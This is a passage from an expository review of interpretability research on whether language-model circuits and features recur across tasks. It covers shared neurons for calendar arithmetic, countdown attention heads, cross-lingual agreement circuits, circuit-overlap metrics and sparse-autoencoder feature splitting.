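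A preliminary check on larger models was less encouraging. For each task, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the most direct influence on the output. In GPT-2 Large, five heads were on both lists. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, no head was on both. Five of the XL heads on the names list played the same role on the colours task, but they were not among the most important there. Knowing what a mover head does would still have helped a researcher, but they would have had to search for the relevant heads again on each task.

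### Adding months in base ten

Small units, like whole heads, can recur across tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, which suggests that the model could start at August and move six places round.

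Feucht and colleagues propose a different procedure. They write it as a causal model, a short list of quantities and the rules for computing each from the others:

> K = the number of the starting month
>
> S = N + K
>
> answer = the month whose number is S mod B

N is the number of months to add, B is the length of the cycle, and "mod" means the remainder after division. For six months after August, K is 8 and N is 6, so S is 14. Dividing 14 by 12, the value of B for months, leaves a remainder of 2, which gives February. Weekdays follow the same rules with B equal to 7 and hours with B equal to 24, while ordinary addition skips the last step. Finding 14 inside the model would distinguish this method from moving around a circle of twelve months, which would never compute 14.

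The model's mistakes suggest that it uses addition. It was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but 55% of the time when the sum was over 12. If it were moving around a circle instead, the step from December to January would be like any other and should cause no special difficulty.

To find where the model stores these quantities, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. An activation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The method looks for a small set of directions, eight in the case of months, that carry one quantity and nothing else. It then replaces only that part of the activation:

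> h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

In the formula, h is the activation on the test prompt, h′ is the activation on another prompt, and the columns of R are the directions. Suppose the test question is which month comes two months after April, and the other is which month comes six months after October. If these directions encode the starting month, the swap should make the model answer December, two months after October.

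On prompts held back from the search, swapping the starting point or the number to add worked between 93% and 99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. These swaps were made at the last position of the prompt, just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked 85% of the time for months and more often for the other tasks. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in that block.

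The strongest evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the answer part of the activation from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months. If the model stores the sum as a plain number, it should answer February whatever the original question was. Swaps like this produced the predicted result at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

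They also made the swap in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition. This should produce 14, because August is month 8. The swap gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never produced the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March but gave different numbers, and a circle of twelve positions cannot explain that difference.

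The circle of months exists in the model at the position of the word "August", but Feucht and colleagues could not find it reliably at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25, well after the model does the addition.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The model represents the sum as positions on several clock-like dials, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found for ordinary addition. Here the dials repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The number 14 is at position 0 on the 2-number dial and at position 4 on the 5- and 10-number dials. On the 20-number dial it is at position 14, which distinguishes it from the number 4. None of the dials repeats every 7, 12 or 24 numbers, whereas one would expect such dials if the model had separate machinery for the calendar.

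Feucht and colleagues located these dials using only addition problems, then used them to push the model towards other answers on the calendar tasks. This worked on average, but only when they made the signal ten times its normal strength, and it largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January".

They then looked for neurons in the layer 18 block that write into the directions carrying the answer. For addition they found 28, about 0.2% of the block. The month task uses 16 neurons, the weekday task 15 and the hour task 26, and all but one of these are among the 28 used for addition. Each neuron follows one dial. A neuron whose dial repeats every 10 numbers responds in the same way to seven months after June and to seven hours after 06:00.

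Switching the neurons off shows how much the tasks depend on them. In the table, the calendar tasks add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged model | With the 28 neurons off | With all *other* neurons in the block off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

This small set of 28 neurons is only part of the mechanism. All the other layers were still working in these tests, and without these neurons the model could still answer half of the questions about hours.

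The shared explanation also leaves out the step that causes most of the errors. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns a sum such as 14 into February. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, moving the activation into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then named the wrong month.

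Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that a general circuit like this one is a reason to trust the model on new problems, as long as the circuit controls the output. These mistakes show how important that condition is.

Weekdays also needed a correction, because the sums come out four too high if Monday counts as 1. Feucht and colleagues adjusted for this but write that they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. They tested only forward addition, so the model might use a different mechanism to work out which month comes four months before July.

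### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, first studied a mechanism in one narrow task, then used ordinary text to find where else it was active. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, for sentences of a fixed length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always got the length exactly right.

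To find out how, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the target length. Suppose the targets are 10 and 6, and the two answers share their first five words. The researchers would cut the 10-word answer off after those five words, then replace the activation at "-word", the token right after the number in the prompt, with the one from the 6-word prompt. If this activation carries the target length, the model should now end the sentence, so the score of "telescope" as the next word should jump.

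It did, provided the replacement was made between about layer 4 and layer 18. In later layers the replacement had little effect, probably because heads in layer 18 read the length from that token and pass it on to the words being written, after which the model no longer depends on the original.

Three heads in layer 18 passed on an unusually large amount from that token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked right at the end. Their combined output rose steadily and peaked just before the target in both short and long sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues, who call them countdown heads, chose them by the size of their output and did not report switching them off, so the evidence for their role is mostly the timing of their activity.

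Prompts often don't state how long a string should be, so the model has to infer the length. If a text contains two random strings of 40 characters, each between backticks, the model predicts that a third will also have about 40 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing backticks with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The activations at a closing backtick evidently encode the length of the string before it.

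### Two curves that line up

In the countdown heads, the key at the closing mark represents the length of the earlier string, and the query represents the position reached in the current string. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded these keys and queries for strings of 5 to 49 characters. The keys and the queries each lie along a curve in activation space, and the two curves line up, so for two of the three heads the query at the 20th character is most similar to the key for a length of about 20.

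The head scores a match by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results. Because both lie on a curve whose points are all about equally far from the centre, the score is highest where position and length agree. If both lay along one straight line, with larger numbers further out, the score would keep rising after the string had passed its target. The remaining head matches each position with a somewhat longer length, which fits with it being active earlier.

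The same keys seem to serve both stated and inferred lengths. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys for requested sentence lengths with those for random strings and for DNA sequences. They matched the key for each length in one type of text to the most similar key in another type. The matched lengths were nearly proportional, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. So one step on the curve can represent a different number of characters or words depending on the text.

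They also recognised the pattern from 2025 work by Gurnee, Ameisen and others, which described aligned curves of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model uses the curves to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. In both models, similarity falls from its peak and then rises slightly again. Two of the three researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent rediscovery. The curves have matching shapes, but nobody has shown that the two models' mechanisms agree in other respects.

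### Searching ordinary text for more uses

The last part of the study is the most relevant to scaling. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged the output of the attention heads in layer 18 at a given distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other distances. This gave them a probe, a direction whose strength they could measure on any text. They ran these probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and 5,000 chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then summarised and labelled the passages that scored highly, and the researchers picked out interesting ones by hand.

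The passages included tweets quoted in news articles, tables made of text characters, haikus, lists of coin tosses and a SHA-256 hash, a code normally written as 64 characters. Keeping track of how much is left helps in all of these, and in several the text never states the length. The researchers got the idea for their experiments with repeated strings from a DNA example in this search.

Finding candidates this way takes little effort, but a high score does not prove that the countdown heads are responsible for the model's output on that passage, because the probe uses the output of the whole attention layer and the researchers did not intervene on the passages they found. They also did not report what share of the high-scoring passages were unrelated to counting.

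### One grammatical operation in many languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, covers far more cases but examines each less closely. It studies subject–verb agreement, the rule that turns "I speak" into "he speaks". Spanish changes the verb for nearly every subject, Swedish uses "talar" for all of them, and English adds an ending only in the third person singular. The study covers 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

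Each prompt asks for a verb's conjugation and ends with a pronoun, leaving the model to supply the verb. Gidi and colleagues used activation patching between prompts that differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" and "he", and measured how far each head moved the model's preference from "speak" towards "speaks". They compared which heads mattered for different languages within the same model.

Among the languages that conjugate, the average correlation between two maps was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the same heads matter in the same proportions and 0 would mean no relation. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the contrast. The maps have a good deal in common, but one map leaves about two-thirds of the variation between heads in another unexplained. Someone who had mapped agreement in Spanish would know which heads to check first in Finnish, but would still need to map Finnish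 separately.

Gidi and colleagues used a broader measure, the rise in the score of the correct word, to include languages without agreement. On this measure, conjugating languages resembled one another much more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. In all six models, English resembled the conjugating languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. They conclude that sharing depends on whether two languages need the same grammatical operation.

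The English result supports that, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Where the verb keeps the same form, changing the pronoun doesn't change the right answer, so a patch has less to restore. The resulting map could be noisier, and a noisy map will correlate weakly with any other.

They also checked whether heads that matter in two languages do similar things in both, and found that the heads' attention patterns were about 93% similar. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they divided attention into just three parts (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and most of it went to "everything else" in every group of languages. The study also leaves out MLP blocks, uses only prompts that the model completed correctly, and never moves an activation from one language to another. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between tasks are much stronger evidence of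 a common mechanism.

### What each case saves

| Case | Tasks covered | Work that remained | How researchers chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and colours (Merullo and colleagues) | 2, with a few heads shared by 2 more | Path patching for each task; three new heads for colours | They had noticed that colours called for a similar strategy |
| Addition (Feucht and colleagues) | 4 | A separate search for directions in each task; the numbering of weekdays; the conversion back to a month, day or hour | All involve adding a number to a starting point |
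| Countdown (Dunefsky and colleagues) | 2 with interventions, several more suggested by the probe | Interventions on each newly found use | A search of ordinary text, then selection by hand |
| Agreement (Gidi and colleagues) | 24 conjugating languages, partly | Patching for each language in each model | Languages with enough verb data and enough correct answers |

In the first case, the names and colours circuits list 57 heads in total, 29 in one and 28 in the other, but only 32 are different. If each head took the same effort to explain, sharing would cut the work by roughly 44%. If every further task needed just three new heads out of 28, the work per task would eventually fall about ninefold, though the total work would still grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Three is probably very optimistic, because 15 of the 18 components used for the greater-than task are missing from the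 names circuit.

These savings also apply to writing the explanation, but that was not most of the work. The researchers had to analyse both tasks to show that they shared a mechanism. They benefit on the next task if they can recognise the mechanism there with a quick test. Feucht and colleagues tried something similar with six rewordings of their calendar questions. Switching off the same 28 neurons lowered accuracy on all six, with no need to search for the neurons again. Such a test shows that the neurons matter to the new task, but not that they do the same thing in it.

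For effort to grow more slowly than the model, each subcircuit would have to cover more tasks in larger models, or recognising it would have to take less work. There is little evidence on the first point. The most important heads overlapped less as GPT-2 got larger, while Gidi and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much its languages share.

The choice of tasks probably makes the saving look larger than it is. Merullo and colleagues picked a second task that seemed to need the same strategy as the first, and Feucht and colleagues studied four kinds of addition. An estimate for a whole model would need tasks picked without regard to similarity. The probe from Dunefsky and colleagues comes closest to that, because it starts from the mechanism and can scan any amount of text without a new analysis for each task. How much checking it would save depends on how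 often it is wrong, which they did not measure.

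## When shared components do not mean a shared mechanism

Two circuits can overlap merely because the model needs some components for nearly every task. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues also compared their names and colours circuits with a circuit for an unrelated task. Li and Subramani (2026) made the same kind of check across six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and found that most of the overlap between whole components had little to do with any particular task.

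### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The 78% overlap between the names and colours circuits is a Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Whether a Jaccard index is high depends on which components the circuits could have contained. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 components: 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 components drawn at random would share two or three, for an index of about 0.05. But if a search method favours MLP blocks so strongly that each circuit consists of 22 of them, any two circuits must share at least 18, because there are only 26 to choose from. Their index then can't be lower than 0.69, even if the tasks have nothing in common. One of the methods Li and Subramani used came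 close to this. Its circuits in Gemma 2 2B had 24 components, of which 20 to 24 on average were MLP blocks.

A second measure concerns reuse within a single task. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each example by taking the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's common circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the share of each example's circuit that is also in the common circuit, averaged over all examples. If an example's circuit has 24 units and 21 of them are in the common circuit, reuse for that example is 88%.

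The third measure, the specificity gap, depends on what happens when researchers remove a circuit:

> gap(A) = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

Removing the addition circuit might lower the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, while removing another task's circuit lowers it by 55 points on average. The 5-point gap would mean that the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the other circuits are.

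A common alternative is to compare a circuit with a random set of units. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made mostly of repeated symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports on, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

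So the heads matter for a task they weren't selected on, and the loss doesn't come merely from deleting eight heads. But heads that the model needs for most tasks would pass this test too. Reuse was also limited within the symbolic prompts. When Li and colleagues took eight heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols and patched them in prompts with another ordering, the results ranged from nearly reproducing the expected change to matching it less well than no patching did.

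### Six tasks at two sizes of unit

The six tasks in Li and Subramani were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the John-and-Mary names task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to find the circuits and 200 others to measure the effect of removing those circuits.

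They worked with whole components and with single MLP neurons, of which these models have between 229,376 and 350,208. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which would take far too long, so they used two methods that estimate the effect of patching all units at once. The first, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), compares a prompt x with an altered prompt x′ that has a different answer:

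> score of unit c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (average gradient of the output score with respect to a_c)

a_c is the unit's activation, and the gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. A unit scores highly if the output is sensitive to its activation and that activation differs between the two prompts. The average covers five points between the prompts because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient with a signal that divides up credit for the output, one layer at a time.

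| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra loss compared with removing random units (share of normal accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

With EAP-IG, a task's circuit has nearly the same components from one example to the next, and removing them greatly reduces performance on the task. But removing another task's circuit reduces performance by only 0.7 points less. With neurons, a task depends much more on its own circuit than on other circuits, but the common circuit covers only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit.

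These tests set activations to zero, which can put a model in a state it would never normally reach. Li and Subramani therefore repeated them with each removed unit's activation set to its average instead, and the EAP-IG gaps were similar, at 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

The averages have some exceptions. Removing the common neurons for the names task left accuracy on that task unchanged. Some models did little better than chance on true-or-false logic, so removing a circuit could hardly make them worse. The neuron circuits are also only relatively specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks.

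The comparison with random units is also imperfect. Li and Subramani drew the random sets from outside the circuit and matched them for the mix of heads and MLP blocks, but a Gemma circuit that contains 22 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only four for the random set. The 56% may therefore arise partly because removing the circuit removes most of the MLP blocks, while removing the random set removes only a few. This doesn't affect the specificity gap, which compares circuits with one another.

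The difference in specificity may come partly from how much was removed. Removing a tenth of Gemma's components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, would probably ruin any task, whereas its neuron circuits contain on average about 1% of the MLP neurons. Results at other circuit sizes are consistent with this. When Li and Subramani included the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they included only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

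### What the shared components are

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 of the 700 components belong to the common circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing useful to copy. Another attends to the parts of the prompt that matter for the task, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in the names task. The third attends partly to the start marker and partly to the prompt, especially the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.

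Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do. Their neuron results suggest that a block's presence in two circuits explains very little by itself, because different tasks evidently use largely different neurons inside the same blocks. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. The average Jaccard index between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was 0.56 when the units were components but close to zero when they were neurons, except for the two sets of science questions.

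That agrees with the addition mechanism described by Feucht and colleagues, in which 28 neurons in one block served four tasks. All four tasks were forms of addition, so they were closely related, like the two sets of science questions.

The components that a task's circuit does not share with other circuits may not explain what is distinctive about the task. Li and Subramani removed these exclusive components separately, using only those that appeared in the circuit for every example of the task. This generally damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. The exclusive components of the other tasks may be noise from the attribution method, or they may contribute to the task only in combination with the shared ones.

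The two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also differ in which components they include in a circuit. For the same model and task, their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. Circuits published by two groups could therefore differ more because of the method than because of the task. RelP's component circuits were also barely more important than random ones, so its larger specificity gap is weak evidence that it finds better circuits.

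These results do not overturn Merullo and colleagues' finding. Their 78% overlap counted only attention heads, whereas most of the components shared by the six tasks were MLP blocks. They also tested the connection between the heads by intervening on it. The overlap alone would not have shown that the two tasks work in the same way.

### The dilemma of granularity

When circuits are described in terms of components, the same parts keep recurring, but researchers learn little about each task from them. Neurons are more informative but rarely recur, even between two examples of the same task. If researchers had to explain every neuron outside the common circuit again for each example, reuse would save only about 4% of the work.

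In tests of Gemma 2 2B with publicly available sparse autoencoders, Li and Subramani found that latents behaved much like neurons, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. Removing a task's own latents reduced its accuracy more than removing another task's did. The difference was 28.3% of the task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was somewhat higher for latents (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), but most of that difference came from addition. Reuse of components was at least 91% on every task.

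The circuits did get smaller, averaging 226 latents instead of 2,242 neurons. This tenfold reduction is useful, but the SAEs left 6% to 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept the unexplained part fixed when they removed latents, so the circuits omit whatever it contributes to a task.

Results on the names task suggest why the finer units recur so rarely. Removing the 256 latents common to the task's prompts had no effect on accuracy. Removing the top tenth of each prompt's own latents lowered the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000, but also removed at least four times as many latents. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

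If feature families account for most of the variation between examples, low reuse may overstate the work that remains. Two prompts could use different latents from one family, such as one that marks Mary as the recipient and another that marks Kelly. A measure of reuse would count these as two unrelated units, although one sentence could describe both. Likewise, two sums with different last digits would activate different entries in the lookup table that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li and Subramani compared individual units without grouping them, so it is still unknown whether families account for most of the variation.

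They also offer a more favourable reading of the component results. Training may lead a model to develop general-purpose machinery, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, that supports many behaviours and helps the model cope with new ones. The shared core would then be worth studying in its own right. This kind of recurrence would reduce the effort of interpretation most, because researchers would have to understand the core only once. But a list of shared components is only a starting point for understanding it, because researchers would still have to explain what the 14 MLP blocks compute.

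These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and from tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani note that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct from those of other tasks, but the opposite is also possible. In a separate test on OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then fell, although for most of that period the model couldn't yet do several of the tasks.

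### One task, several mechanisms

A shared circuit can also mislead when it is really two circuits joined together. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing tasks on purpose. They combined addition problems with prompts that list several objects and the box each one is in, then leave the model to name the object in one of the boxes. They then searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one circuit that covered the whole mixture, keeping the top 5% of the connections between components. Their score for faithfulness is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection disrupted:

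| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition alone | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes alone | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model does not handle both tasks in the same way. The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks, but faithfulness alone would not have revealed that it is essentially a union of the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for boxes.

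The same thing could happen by accident within what researchers regard as a single task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter. Some variants of the names task, for example, had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on a variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

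In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant (median Jaccard index 0.54). In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did (0.55), and in seven pairs, neither did (0.45). The amount of overlap between two circuits therefore barely helps predict whether an explanation carries over in both directions or only one.

Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The one-way pairs are more difficult to interpret, because the harder variant may use everything the easier one uses, plus something extra. Llama's circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but its circuit for sums of two did not cover sums of three. In such a case, a researcher could understand both variants by studying only the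 harder one.

The totals also depend heavily on which variants Rai and colleagues wrote. The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so changing the surface form does not always change the mechanism.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting a task's examples into groups with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits. This sorting put the two variants into different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other 129 pairs, it did not consistently produce better-separated circuits than random grouping did. The procedure can find clear differences, but researchers still have to work out what each group represents, which adds to the work of matching.

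### The same head, receiving different signals

Even when the same head does the same job in two prompts, it may rely on different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits one prompt at a time, looking at what causes each head to attend where it does. The score a head gives to an earlier position depends on the activation there, x_s, and the activation at the current position, x_d. It can be written as a sum over pairs of directions:

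> score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from the head's weights. Each term is large when the current position contains a lot of uₖ and the earlier one a lot of vₖ. Since both activations are sums of earlier components' outputs, Franco and colleagues can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. They call these contributions signals, and remove the most influential ones one by one until the head no longer attends strongly to the earlier position.

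In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the names task fell into two clusters according to whether the right answer was the first or the second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they clustered by wording instead. One of GPT-2's Name Mover Heads, which copy the answer to the output, appeared in both clusters but received very different signals in each.

The correct next word after "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" is "Kelly", the second name. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and this helps direct the Name Mover Head there. When the correct answer is the first name, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. An account based only on sentences where the second name is correct would correctly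 identify the head and what it copies, but it would wrongly explain why the head copies that name when the first name is correct.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals, but many signals had no good description. By their criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model they tested. The method also does not trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal.

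Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and studied it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same components recurred across the four languages, as earlier work had found. When they also compared signals, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages had some signals in common, while other signals were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.83 between circuit distance and difference in syntax. They call this result suggestive, as it comes from only six pairs of languages.

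In their work on verb agreement, Gidi and colleagues compared the importance of heads across languages. The finding calls for caution in interpreting that comparison, because two languages could use the same heads to the same extent and still need partly separate explanations of the signals those heads receive.

### A common core across prompts

Even when a mechanism varies between prompts, part of it may be stable, and researchers could learn that part once. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for a stable part in how Gemma 2 2B represents toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. They then built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders to trace which latents raised the probe's score on each prompt.

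The graphs shared a core but otherwise varied from prompt to prompt. Over 100 prompts per concept, the latents that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. This is a weak comparison, because a random latent in a sparse dictionary is seldom active. A more informative baseline would be latents that are common in similar text on other subjects.

One of the two most useful latents for toxicity, which appears in about half of the prompts, responds to derogatory language about people's mental capacity, so it could plausibly be part of a mechanism for recognising insults. The most informative latent for sentiment appears in 87 of 100 prompts but is about equally active on positive and negative ones, so Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the type of text rather than the sentiment.

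One latent appears in the graphs of 71 prompts that require multi-step reasoning and in none of the prompts that require only recall. It is frequent and specific, so it would pass the kind of test that the component circuits failed. But it responds to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual", which happen to be common in the reasoning prompts, and it does not explain how the model works out the answers.

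## How the number of distinct features grows

In the effort formula, the number of types grew only as the square root of the number of instances. Whether real networks behave like this depends on how many distinct features they contain, and nobody has a reliable way to count them. The count depends on the size of the dictionary, much as the overlap between circuits depended on the size of the unit.

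### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three such latents, and one of 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting.

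Each of the three latents made sense on its own. One responded mainly to letters in base64 text and another mainly to digits. The digit latent did little to promote more digits, which is correct because this model reads neighbouring digits as a single token, so one digit token never follows another. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for a separate latent for encoded text before the larger dictionary revealed one.

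A single feature can split into many latents. One dictionary has over a hundred that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues suggest treating such latents as a family with two variables, the token and its context, which would make a hundred of them easy to describe. But latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so a researcher can't simply file each new latent under an old one.

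Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the network has a definite number of features, and a researcher could start with a small dictionary and use a larger one where the detail matters.

The number of distinct features may instead never settle. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting them to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tests this on a network with 64 hidden neurons and a task simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising across all the dictionary sizes tested, and with a penalty of 10, the features disappeared.

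Researchers can tell which penalty gives a sensible count in a toy network, but not in a language model. The paper argues that comparisons between networks are still valid if the settings are identical, and a comparison would be enough to measure growth. But it is not obvious what identical settings would mean for two models of very different sizes.

### New latents or divided ones

A larger dictionary may split the smaller one's latents more finely, or it may pick up features that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished the two cases with a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the error in reconstructing the activations,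 it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by direction. They classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because latents below that cutoff tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher.

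The other 879 latents overlap with the 768 in the smaller dictionary. By this count, about six in seven of the 768 extra latents represent new information, and the rest divide existing information more finely. However, this is the smallest pair of dictionaries, and the proportion could be quite different for dictionaries with millions of latents.

Some of the overlapping latents resembled several latents from a smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Training favours having few active latents, so it pushes larger dictionaries towards learning combinations, even though these add no information.

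To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the latents' output directions instead of the model's activations. It represented the 49,152 latents of one dictionary using 2,304 shared parts, about four for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

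This could help interpretation scale. If most latents are combinations, their number is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since 2,304 parts taken four at a time allow more than a trillion combinations. But the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which somebody would still have to explain. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models and no very large dictionaries. They doubt that any single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

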